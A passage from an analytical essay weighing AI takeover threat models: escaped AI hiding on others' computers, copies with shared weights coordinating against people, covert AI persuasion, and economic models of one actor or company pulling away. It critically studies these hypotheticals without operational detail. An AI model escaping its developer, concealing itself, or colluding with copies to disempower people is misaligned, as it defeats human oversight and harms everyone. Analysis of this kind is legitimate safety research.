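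A developer might also have trouble finding work for so many copies. A new drug needs clinical trials, a new machine needs a factory, and both need customers and often a regulator's approval. A manager who suddenly got a million new employees could not use most of them, however clever they were. If other developers caught up within a year or two, the first AI population might not have earned much by then.

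These delays matter less for trading, writing software and AI research, which need little besides computers. Some copies could also manage the others. Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't depend much on there being hundreds of millions of copies. A few hundred thousand that were excellent researchers, never slept and had somewhere safe to work would be dangerous enough if they wanted to overthrow humanity.

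The assumption that the AI systems would work together is more important. Karnofsky says a balance of power between companies or countries wouldn't protect people if all their AI systems were on the same side, but he gives little reason in this essay to think they would be. Whether they would cooperate matters just as much for groups of people.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the AI to rebels who don't attack the government until they see a chance to win together. The comparison leaves out an advantage for the defenders, since nearly everybody would have reason to oppose an AI that wanted to overthrow humanity, whereas rebels in most civil wars have the support of a good part of the population.

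### Very capable, but able to conquer everyone?

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argues in *The bullseye framework* that even very capable AI would probably be unable to conquer the world. Eight billion people already have general intelligence, and none of them can do it. Developers would remove the flaws that made an AI worse at its job, but they might never notice its flaws in other areas. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, which did not harm his chess. An AI could likewise be a superb engineer and still have delusions about how to take over a country.

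Titotal also doubts that an AI could work out a plan for conquest by thought alone. Some problems are too complicated to calculate exactly, even with far more computing power than anyone will ever have. An AI trying to build tiny self-copying factories out of proteins, for example, would probably need many experiments. These would take time, some would fail, and people might notice them. A failed attack would put everyone on guard against the next one.

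A reader replied that developers will deliberately train AI in many of the skills a takeover would require, such as cybersecurity, engineering, research and running large organizations. The reader added that running a multinational company has much more in common with taking control of people than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories. Another participant thought the AI would have to be close to the best in all of these areas at once, which they considered very unlikely because hardly any human is.

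The comparison with human beings is weak, because an AI could run many copies and give each a different job. The point about experiments is stronger, but it counts mainly against plans that require new technology. For example, nobody has conquered a country with self-copying factories, so an AI would have to find out by trial and error whether it could. But people have staged coups and bought political influence for centuries, and any AI trained on human books would know a lot about how they did it.

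Barnett raised a different objection in comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. He argued that taking over the world gets harder as technology improves. His reason was that by the time a small group of ordinary citizens could build a very capable AI, large companies and governments would already have many such AIs, which would have a stake in stopping the newcomer.

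Dung answered that the earlier AI systems would have to be both safe and good enough at defense to stop the later ones, and he was not confident that they would be. Barnett's argument works well for a hacker or an escaped AI that starts from nothing, but much less well for someone inside a government or a leading AI company, who might control the systems meant to provide the defense.

### How well AI persuades people

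All of these plans eventually need help from people, such as voters, ministers or someone willing to rent out a warehouse, so it matters how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, an AI or a person tried to change a participant's mind about a British policy in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

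The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost. In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers persuaded people to give Save the Children about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus than people gave after an unrelated chat, and AI got about 21 pence more.

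The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. It answered almost at once, with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. There was no sign of the mysterious power over human minds that AI has in some takeover stories.

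*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The researchers tested seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people.

But most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Anyone who wanted to keep a population's support this way would therefore have to keep talking to people.

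A company whose chatbot millions of people use every day could use it to shift public opinion, and might hope to do so unnoticed. Even a small shift could decide a close election, though it would not be enough to make a country accept a dictator.

If the company argued openly for a would-be ruler, opponents would notice and could respond with AI of their own. They would lose this defense if one company made all the persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such a company could choose which positions its models would argue for, which would give it influence even if every campaign had equal access to them.

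Warning people about AI persuasion may help, though the evidence is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants, in which a short general warning made people less susceptible to political arguments from AI. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. That AI was talking people out of false beliefs, and it was much less persuasive when it had to argue without evidence, so the people it persuaded despite the warning may have been responding to good evidence rather than being gullible.

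None of these experiments tested whether an officer would betray the government or a landlord would hide an AI from the police. Most people would need much more persuading to risk prison than to change a survey answer or give away a few pence. But a conspiracy needs only a few recruits, and an AI that could talk to millions of people could look for those already angry, greedy or lonely enough to help. We can infer very little from the average effect on opinion about how many such people there are.

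### Breaking in and staying in

An AI that escaped from its developer would also need to get into other people's computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that AI agents entered real outside systems during tests that year. This makes it hard to argue that an escaped AI would lack the skill for the first step in Karnofsky's story.

The later steps are much harder. The AI would have to copy itself onto machines powerful enough to run it. These are expensive and usually busy, so their owners would probably notice unauthorized use. The AI would then need a steady income and at least a few reliable human helpers, and it would have to keep all of this hidden for months while it grew. An owner who discovered it could disconnect the machines and fix the flaw that had let it in. The AI would then have to start again somewhere else, with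 people already looking for it.

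## The objection that a group making up most of the world can always dominate the rest

An escaped AI that hides on other people's machines starts with almost nothing, but many warnings about AI takeover concern a later world in which AI systems already do most of the work in companies, laboratories and armies. It seems obvious that these systems together could overpower people if they wanted to. Barnett objects that the same is true of a great many human groups, and that nobody worries about them.

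Barnett made the objection in April 2024, in reply to a forum post in which Chris Leong shared Dung's paper. Dung's argument has four premises. It is practically possible to build AI that could disempower humanity by 2100. If such AI can be built, competition and poor coordination will lead somebody to build it. Some of these systems will have goals their designers didn't want, because it is hard to give AI the intended goals. Those systems will try to disempower humanity, because doing so would help achieve many such goals.

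Barnett thought the last premise proved too much, because large countries also have goals that differ from everyone else's, and they don't usually try to take over the world. Countries may lack the power to do so, but Barnett pointed out that it is "trivial to carve up subsets of humanity" that hold more than 99% of all wealth and resources, and that such a group could take control of the world if its members united behind that goal. Such groups don't unite, largely because their members aren't coordinated, and Barnett thought AI systems might not be either.

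People who live outside Denmark own more than 99% of the world's wealth and command nearly all of its soldiers, so the Danes could not stop them if they all decided to seize Denmark. The Danes can ignore this because those people are grouped only by where they live, with no common leader or plan and no way to make one.

### A majority needs no help from AI

A made-up formula shows what is wrong with treating the power of a majority as a discovery about AI. Suppose two sides fight for control of the world, and a united side with a share *s* of the world's resources wins with probability

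*s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²).

The odds of winning are the square of the ratio of resources, so a side with twice its opponent's resources has four-to-one odds of winning.

| Share of the world's resources | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 99.99% |

By this calculation, a united side with 99% of all resources wins about 99.99% of the time, whether it consists of AI systems or of people who don't live in Denmark. The exact formula makes little difference. If the odds equaled the ratio of resources instead of its square, the larger side would still win 99% of the time.

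A fact favors one view over another only if it is more likely under the first view than under the second. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, that AI has a special power to let small actors conquer large ones. This person then learns that a united group of AI systems holding 99% of the world's resources would almost certainly win. That is about 99.99% likely to be true whether or not AI has the special power, so the odds stay at one to four.

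A takeover by an actor with 0.01% of the world's resources would be much stronger evidence of a special power. According to the formula, such an actor would succeed about once in 100 million attempts without the power. If the power raised the chance to one in ten, success would be ten million times as likely with it, and seeing the takeover would raise the odds that the power exists from 1:4 to 2.5 million:1. The formula is made up and shouldn't be trusted at such extremes, and the conclusion would come too late to be of much use. But a small actor's takeover of a single company or country would provide the same kind of evidence, and people might learn of it in time.

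The calculation doesn't show that a world full of powerful AI would be safe. If the rest of the world really had united against Denmark, the Danes would still be in danger, even though any other majority could have done the same. Their safety depends on whether the majority is united and hostile, which can't be inferred from its size.

### What a claim about AI has to explain

A reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* proposed using economic power to set an upper bound on what an actor would need at the start to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. An AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably take over by military force, without any unproven methods of persuasion or manipulation. If such methods work, a much smaller share might be enough.

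The reader also wanted a lower bound and suggested looking at the most persuasive people in history, since none of them took over the world but some came fairly close. Kokotajlo doubted there was an obvious measure. He thought it might help to list the skills that could give one faction a permanent advantage, then find a way to measure each.

The upper bound is useful for sorting takeover scenarios. If an AI earns half the world's income by trading and then wins a war, its wealth explains the victory, and the surprising part is how it got so rich. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI workers grow to the size of a large country before they fight, is mostly of this kind. A scenario in which an escaped AI talks or hacks its way into control while it is still poor is a much better test of whether AI changes who can conquer whom.

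In the claim "AI could take over", "AI" may mean one running system, every copy of one model, or all the AI systems in the world. A person can easily establish the claim for all of them together and then talk as if it were true of one. Barnett has also written that he doesn't know how to define the point at which "AI could take over from humanity", and he expects people to disagree for years about whether AI has reached it. Some of that disagreement would disappear if people said which actor they meant and what share of the world it already held.

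### Majorities are not agents

Barnett also argues that a single agent rarely holds most of the power in any large system. Wealth among people, power among nations and revenue among businesses are all distributed very unequally, but it seems rare for one agent to have more than about 80% of the total. He therefore thinks it unlikely that one unified AI could easily take over the world.

Groups that hold 99% of the world's wealth are trivial to find, even when no individual is powerful. In a world of 1,000 people who each have 0.1% of the wealth, any 990 of them hold 99%, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of that size. Each person belongs to 99% of these groups but gains nothing from it.

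To turn one of the groups into an agent, somebody would have to choose its members, get them to agree on a plan and persuade them that they would be safe afterwards. The members would have reason to doubt this, because once the 990 had robbed the ten outsiders, any 980 of the winners could rob the other ten winners.

There is good evidence that no agent holds 80% in the modern world as a whole, but the evidence is weaker for parts of it. Within most countries, the government controls far more than 80% of the armed force. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series on a military history blog, describes how Rome reached a similar position in Italy. Between 298 and 290 BC, Rome fought a coalition of Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls, which included nearly every non-Greek power not yet part of Rome's empire. After Rome won, the Greek powers brought in King Pyrrhus to fight it, and they lost too. According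 to ACOUP, once such attempts to balance against the strongest state fail, every state's interests change completely. Opposing the strongest state makes sense while there is a chance of stopping it, but afterwards it is usually safer to be its friend.

Power can be divided for centuries and then end up with one winner, so the fact that it is divided now doesn't rule this out. But Rome was already one of the strongest states in Italy when the coalitions formed. It is a better precedent for a great power than for an actor that starts with nothing.

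One critic suggested that Barnett add biological species to the list. Humans hold an overwhelming share of the power on Earth, although they have never acted as one agent. Chimpanzees have lost much of their forest to people who were competing with one another. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's review, another reader noted that England had ruled more people than any other empire, and said that Western Europe had come close to a DSA, especially if we count European culture as a unit. The European powers were not a unit, so none of them had a DSA, but most of the peoples they colonized were not protected by the rivalry between them.

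These examples seriously undermine the hope that disunity among AI systems will be enough to protect people. The formula assumes that everybody outside the attacking side fights back, but many might stay out of the fight. Suppose AI systems hold 99% of the world's resources and people hold 1%. If a third of the AI systems attack people and the rest do nothing, the attackers have 33 times the resources of their victims and win about 99.9% of the time under the same made-up rule. If the other two thirds defend people, the attackers win only about 20% of the time.

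Barnett expects many AI systems to have a stake in preventing a takeover, and this matters more to people's safety than whether the systems are united. The same is true of countries. A single large country could overrun Denmark if everyone else stood aside, so Denmark has joined a military alliance to ensure that others would help defend it.

### Gradual coordination and a rising threshold

Barnett accepts that AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people do. But he expects this ability to improve gradually, so that people would see AI systems combining into larger and larger blocs and could pull back before the harm became extreme. He also expects people to hand over control when AI systems are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. If perfectly coordinated AI is dangerous, people's smarter descendants would be better able to deal with it.

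A critic pointed out that developers already merge AI models by combining their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Barnett replied that this doesn't reliably turn two agents into one that pursues both their goals, which a merger would have to do to create a unified actor. Another critic thought people might see the danger coming and still do too little, as they have with climate change.

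Gradual improvement in coordination could also have sudden effects. In the formula, a bloc that grows from 40% to 60% of the world's resources raises its chance of winning from 31% to 69%. Like Karnofsky's rebels, the AI systems might do nothing visible until they expected to win together. Barnett's argument is a good reason not to expect perfect unity to appear overnight, but a weaker reason to expect a clear warning, since the AI systems might need only enough unity to win.

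Barnett argues that taking over the world gets harder as technology improves, but his argument is about the power of a single AI. His analogy is that inventing a gun doesn't make you very powerful if other people can have guns too. The formula also implies that if one AI and all its competitors become a thousand times as capable, its share and its chance of winning stay the same.

This objection must be right, because a decisive strategic advantage is an advantage over others. But it assumes that the others get the same technology in time, which depends on how long technological leads last.

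The rising threshold also doesn't protect people from AI systems in general. It makes conquering other AIs harder for any one AI, but people improve much more slowly and fall behind all of them. Their safety then depends on the AIs' goodwill or on disagreements among them.

### One agent that cares about nobody else

Dung did not find the comparison with human groups very persuasive. He imagined a single coordinated human agent who was powerful enough to control humanity and did not care at all about other people's freedom or welfare. He thought it plausible that this agent would try to take control, often with terrible results such as extinction. He agreed that the outcome would be hard to predict if either the coordination or the total indifference were missing.

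He is right that we can learn little about such an agent from the people outside Denmark. They have never acted as a single group, and some of them care about Danes. If an AI system really were one agent with no concern for people, the fact that large groups of humans rarely attack small ones would be no reason to feel safe.

But Dung's reply only describes the kind of agent that would be dangerous. It doesn't show that AI will be like that. If the AI in his argument is a single system, we need evidence that one system could become powerful enough to defeat everybody else, including other AI. If it is all AI systems combined, we need evidence that they would act together. Dung's four premises don't provide evidence for either claim.

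Barnett also doubts that AI would be indifferent to humans. People care only partly about random strangers, and he thinks AI trained on human writing could easily care about humans as much. Even a completely selfish agent might expect a war to do it more harm than good, though that doesn't affect whether it could win.

After Dung's reply, the objection still counts against any argument that adds up the power of many AI systems and then treats them as one agent, but not against an argument about a system that is one agent from the start. Anyone who makes the second kind of argument, however, has to explain how that system became so powerful.

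### Systems with the same weights

AI systems may be much more united than an arbitrary group of people, because a developer can run millions of copies of the same model. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay about the central claim of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers AI about as smart as the author's friends. One copy running at normal human speed could not take over the world, or even get past a major company's security. But billions of copies running 100 times as fast could form an "AI Collective", which would probably soon surpass humans economically, scientifically and militarily.

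A billion copies at that speed would do as much thinking as 100 billion people, more than ten times the number alive today. By that measure they would be a majority of the world's minds, and it is no surprise that a united majority could dominate the rest. The interesting question is whether the copies would act as a collective.

Barnett doubts that they would do so automatically. He expects several projects to train different models, and developers to train each model further for different jobs. Even exact copies may have conflicting goals if each cares about itself, because a copy that wants to keep running does not get what it wants when another copy runs instead.

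Some people think that copies would cooperate anyway, because each would realize that the others reason the same way and will make the same choice. Barnett replies that most of the difficulty of coordination lies in communicating and combining efforts without waste. Large organizations struggle with this even when their members want the same thing, since two employees who agree completely can still order the same part twice.

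Whether the copies would cooperate depends largely on what kind of goal they share. If a model has learned to do whatever its user asks, two copies that work for competing companies will try to beat each other. But if training has accidentally given the model a goal for the world as a whole, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, every copy has the same reason to help the others. The same would be true if a developer had built a secret loyalty into the model.

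Shared weights also change the odds that a conspiracy will find enough members. Suppose a plot needs 500 out of 1,000 potential members, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to join. If they are people who decide independently, about ten will be willing, and there is practically no chance of finding even 50. If they are copies with identical dispositions, there is a 99% chance that none will be willing and a 1% chance that all will. The average number willing is ten in both cases, but only the copies could realistically carry out the plot.

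Real copies would fall between these extremes, since they would see different information and receive different instructions. Still, the example shows why it is risky to assume that AI systems won't unite just because people don't. A person who wants to overthrow the government has to find each accomplice separately, but a flaw in one copy of a model may be present in nearly all of them.

Using several models from different developers would reduce the danger, and Barnett expects this to happen. An engineer who discussed the argument with him was less sure, because the best model costs so much to train that the market may become a natural monopoly, and customers would have little reason to pay for anything else. The engineer suggested limiting the messages AI systems can send one another and giving them short memories, which would make it hard for copies to plan an attack together. Copies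 with the same flaw might still misbehave separately.

Different models could also unite around a common grievance. Barnett proposes giving AI systems legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt. This would work best for systems that want things the law can give them.

Shared weights therefore weaken Barnett's comparison between AI systems and human groups, but they don't affect the calculation about majorities. If a billion copies united and won, their numbers and unity would explain the victory, though the ability of so large a group to unite would be new.

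### From almost nothing to almost everything

AI systems own nothing today. If they came to hold 99% of the world's wealth and military force, that would be one of the largest shifts of power in history, even if taking the last 1% were easy. Barnett's objection applies only to the last 1%. Someone who predicts that AI will gain most of the world's power, and that people will then depend on its goodwill, is making a substantial claim, provided they give reasons to expect AI to gain that power.

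Barnett does not deny that this may happen. In the discussion of Dung's paper, he said it is more or less the default outcome for humans to receive less than 1% of the world's income but live well and be treated decently. He considers this acceptable. In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he says that probably no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with their own goals to campaign for legal rights instead, then get jobs and trade their labor for property.

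More recently, Barnett has distinguished violent disempowerment, in which AI systems take power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people willingly transfer power to them through law and trade. He considers violent disempowerment bad and unlikely, though not impossible, and peaceful disempowerment probably good or at least neutral.

Barnett also helps run an AI company, Mechanize, and acknowledges that he stands to profit from his views, though he says he developed them before he was in a position to. His financial interest is a reason to look more closely at his forecast that AI systems will gain power peacefully and treat people well, but it doesn't affect the argument about majorities.

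People might stay in charge by owning the companies and machines, as a class of rentiers living off an AI economy to which they contribute little or nothing. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that this is possible, and may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view, but that it is unlikely to happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own everything at the beginning.

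Ownership can also be a misleading measure of an actor's share. If people own every data center and every robot but AI systems operate them, people have 100% of the wealth on paper but perhaps very little they could use in a fight. Similarly, owning tanks does little for a government that has lost the loyalty of the soldiers who operate them. AI systems could therefore become the more powerful side without any change in wealth statistics.

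A group can also go from having no power to having almost all of it without harming anyone, as each generation of children does. Barnett compares giving AI systems some control of the future to giving it to human children, who may not share his values either. The comparison is partly fair, since most people don't regard growing up as a takeover. But parents spend many years raising their children, who usually care about them, and no generation consists of millions of copies of one person. We don't yet know whether AI systems will resemble children in these ways, and we can't infer it from the fact that they would win if they fought us.

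The rise of AI as a whole is also different from the rise of one AI system or company. AI systems could go from doing almost none of the world's work to doing 99% of it while no single actor ever controlled more than 5%. People might then lose most of their influence without anyone gaining a DSA. Evidence that AI is doing more of the world's work is therefore not enough to show that a small actor could win. The same actor would have to control a growing share of that work, or find a way to take over while its share was still small.

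## How states and firms that already start large could pull away

To control half of the world's resources, a superpower would have to grow by a much smaller factor than a startup would. An actor with a starting share *s* must outgrow everyone else by a factor of (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is 3 for a share of 25%, 99 for 1% and 9,999 for 0.01%. If the rest of the world did not grow, the actor would have to double in size about 1.6, 6.6 or 13.3 times, respectively.

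According to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the United States produces about 25% of world output, and together with its allies more than half. Britain produces about 3% and the Netherlands about 1%. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a company that produces $10 billion a year has a share of 0.01%. Even the biggest technology companies are small on this scale. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about $410 billion a year. A company that collected a quarter of this would have a share of about 0.1%.

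The rest of the world would grow too, so the actor's progress depends on how much faster it grows. The last column of this table assumes that the actor doubles in size every year while everyone else doubles every four years.

| Starting share | Example | Growth needed relative to the rest | Doublings | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | United States | 3 times | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 3% | Britain | 32 times | 5.0 | 6.7 |
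| 1% | Netherlands | 99 times | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.1% | Company with a quarter of cloud spending | 999 times | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.01% | Company producing $10 billion a year | 9,999 times | 13.3 | 17.7 |

With the same advantage in growth, the United States reaches that point in about two years and the smallest company in almost 18. The company would have to keep its advantage more than eight times as long, while everyone else tried to copy it.

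An actor's share of the world's computing power can differ considerably from its share of economic output. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the West has a decisive advantage in AI chips, but that it depends on Taiwan to make the best ones, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could reverse that advantage. A company with a tiny share of world output could own a large share of the world's AI chips. If AI came to do most of the world's work, the company's share of chips would be a better guide to its prospects than its current share of output.

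### How one country could outgrow the rest

Christiano thought a major power might pull ahead until it could easily win a war. Davidson gives two arguments that the leading country might not need to fight, because its economy could outgrow all the others combined.

Davidson's first argument is about how growth might change after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do all the work people do. Economies have been doubling roughly every 30 years. If two countries both grow at this rate, the ratio between them never changes. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Davidson models the result as

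*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. It follows that a country's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output, so bigger economies grow faster.

Suppose one economy starts eight times as large as another and initially grows at 3% a year. The smaller one then starts at about 0.4% a year. After 30 years the larger economy has grown tenfold and the smaller one by about 13%, so the larger is now 71 times as big. Three years later the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can't describe the whole process. The leader doesn't need infinite growth to pull away, but Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years. He finds it plausible that advanced technology could double it in weeks. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very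 much.

The model so far assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own output. But countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. If the United States, with 25% of world output, tried to grow without trading, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely leave the others behind.

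Davidson thinks the United States might pull away through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. We get nearly the same figure if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third to eight thirds. The same gain would still leave a small actor with a small share. A country with 1% of world output would reach only 7.5%, and a company with 0.01% would reach 0.08%.

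No country can make everything it needs, however. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the American share unchanged. But the damage might not be equal. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it and the others lost only one third, the country's share would fall to 43%.

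A gradual separation would be safer. The leader could also use the threat of a break to negotiate trade terms that kept it ahead. If the economy was doubling every year or faster, the leader might think permanent dominance was worth some lost growth.

### Copying, and factories in other countries

Davidson considers the copying of technology a much more serious obstacle. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States during parts of the 20th century by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build when it announced its o1 model with a graph showing that performance improved when the model did more computing before it answered. A company that sells access to its model also lets competitors train their own models on the answers.

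To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. It would make its country poorer in the short run to keep other countries poorer still, and the companies would lobby against it. Many Americans would also object to cutting off friendly democracies.

Another difficulty is that most of the world's machines, raw materials and workers are outside the United States. AI that can think but do little physical work is most useful to the people who have these. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots with the equipment they already have, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States for this reason, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. American companies might still buy up the foreign factories, or tell their AI not to help anyone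 copy their products.

Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. Two kinds of actor might manage this. A small group that had seized the government could use obedient AI to control the whole economy and block any sale it disliked. Or the United States and its allies could extend their current controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. The second route has fewer steps, since these countries already produce more than half of world output and have some of the controls in place. But it would leave dozens of countries dominant, and they might not stay united.

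A bloc might hesitate to start, because some of its members could later leave the others behind in the same way. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this, or AI might help the members make binding promises. A single country would face less of this risk, because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away. That power also makes it important who controls the government.

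### Taking resources that nobody owns

Davidson's second argument is that a country could get ahead by claiming new resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have so much more energy than everyone else that its current share of the world economy would hardly matter.

This could create a dominant country or only preserve one, depending on how countries claim space, which Davidson leaves open. If each country claims space in proportion to its output, a country with 60% of the economy gets 60% of the solar system, so its share stays the same. If whoever arrives first can keep the others out, the same country might get more than 90%.

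A temporary lead could become permanent even if countries claim resources in space only in proportion to their economic output. Suppose a country briefly produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. The others eventually catch up as technology approaches its limits. But if the country claimed 90% of the solar system while it was ahead, the others combined would still have only a ninth of its resources.

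### One company against the world

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could do all this, and calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by being the first to automate AI research, making rapid progress, and then using its better algorithms to attract investors and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favorable rules or sabotage its competitors. It would then in effect control nearly all of the world's thinking, adjusted for quality.

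The company would still own few factories. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so the company couldn't buy half of it even with $1 trillion a year. It would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth of them and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months.

Davidson originally estimated that, soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that speed the company would need almost nine years, during which it would have to keep its monopoly and persuade the government to leave it alone. Davidson later thought faster doubling was more likely, because the company might have AI far beyond AGI by the time it started building. A company is also easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help its competitors.

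In this example, the company starts with a quarter of a percent of the world's capital, which is far less than a superpower has but a huge amount for a company. Getting that first $1 trillion of machines without being stopped may be as hard as the nine doublings that follow. A government would have strong reason to intervene, because factories that can double in a month can also make weapons.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

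Sytsma's report for the research organization RAND is about when a temporary lead turns into lasting economic dominance, or a "decisive economic advantage". The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it.

At first the leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gains on the follower for reasons outside the model. The head start then fades, and the gaps grow or shrink by themselves. If *x* is the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, both measured in logarithms, and neither side is short of hardware, then

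rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *βz*

rate of change of *z* = *ρx* + *bz*.

*a* and *b* measure how each gap changes on its own. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up by copying. *β* measures how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and *ρ* measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. When *a* and *b* are both negative, the gaps widen if *βρ* is greater than *ab*.

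Suppose each gap shrinks by 20% a year on its own, so that *ab* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually widen by about 10% a year, even though the follower is constantly copying the leader. If *a* is positive, better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, as in Bostrom's fast takeoff, and the leader can pull away without its customers' help.

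A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, because it can't use more AI than its chips can run. But the leader also has more income than the follower to spend on chips. If it spends enough, and learns enough from running them, the shortage eventually protects its lead, because the follower can't afford to keep up. When hardware is plentiful, investors who respond slowly delay the point at which the leader pulls away, but don't prevent it.

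Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs, and the length of the head start hardly changed that share. The length had more effect on how extreme the gap became. With a three-month head start and slow investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39% of runs. With a 24-month head start and fast investment, this happened in 62% of runs. A bloc that starts level with its rival has to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to become 100 times as rich in 20 years.

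These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's parameters, so they are not probabilities that one bloc will dominate. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for *β* and *ρ*, and therefore draws each at random between 0 and 1. With *ab* at 0.04, about 83% of draws make *βρ* large enough for the gaps to widen when hardware is plentiful. Sytsma also draws *a* between −0.3 and 0.5, so AI directly speeds up its own improvement in five eighths of the runs. Someone who thought these effects were weak would choose smaller ranges and find much less divergence.

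Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 involved AI that sped up its own improvement. Reinvestment in hardware caused 80 of the others, and learning from wide use caused two. In this model, economic feedback can produce extreme dominance without a self-improvement takeoff, but it rarely does so within 20 years.

Sytsma also asked what the follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. "Full denial" means restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing the growth of its data centers. "Containment" means keeping its AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

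| Policy | AI speeds up its own improvement | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Full denial, medium strength | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, medium strength | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting sooner helped, but even early, strong denial prevented only about a quarter of the extreme gaps in the self-improving cases. The second column is based on only about 80 runs, so small differences in it mean little.

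The model measures income per person, so the same "decisive" gap could make a superpower dominant but leave a small country merely very rich. Suppose a bloc became 100 times as rich per person as everyone else. If it had 1% of the world's people, it would produce about half of world output. If it had 0.01%, it would produce about 1%. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would produce about 80%.

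Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and that nobody loses control of it. The analysis also includes only two blocs, so it leaves out the possibility that several followers trade and share technology, which was Davidson's first obstacle. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption about labor and finds that extra AI then brings diminishing returns, which need not prevent dominance.

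### Why a rich country would still fear a poor one's missiles

Neither economic analysis shows that the winner could rule anyone. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters the Russian government considers vital, because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. Those weapons could still destroy American cities if the American economy were 1,500 times the size of Russia's.

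Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI might provide. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state defeat its opponents in most conflicts, but would not remove their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It might come from swarms of advanced drones, for example, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the ability to retaliate and leave every rival at the state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a DSA against a nuclear power, though subnuclear dominance could still be terrible for countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them.

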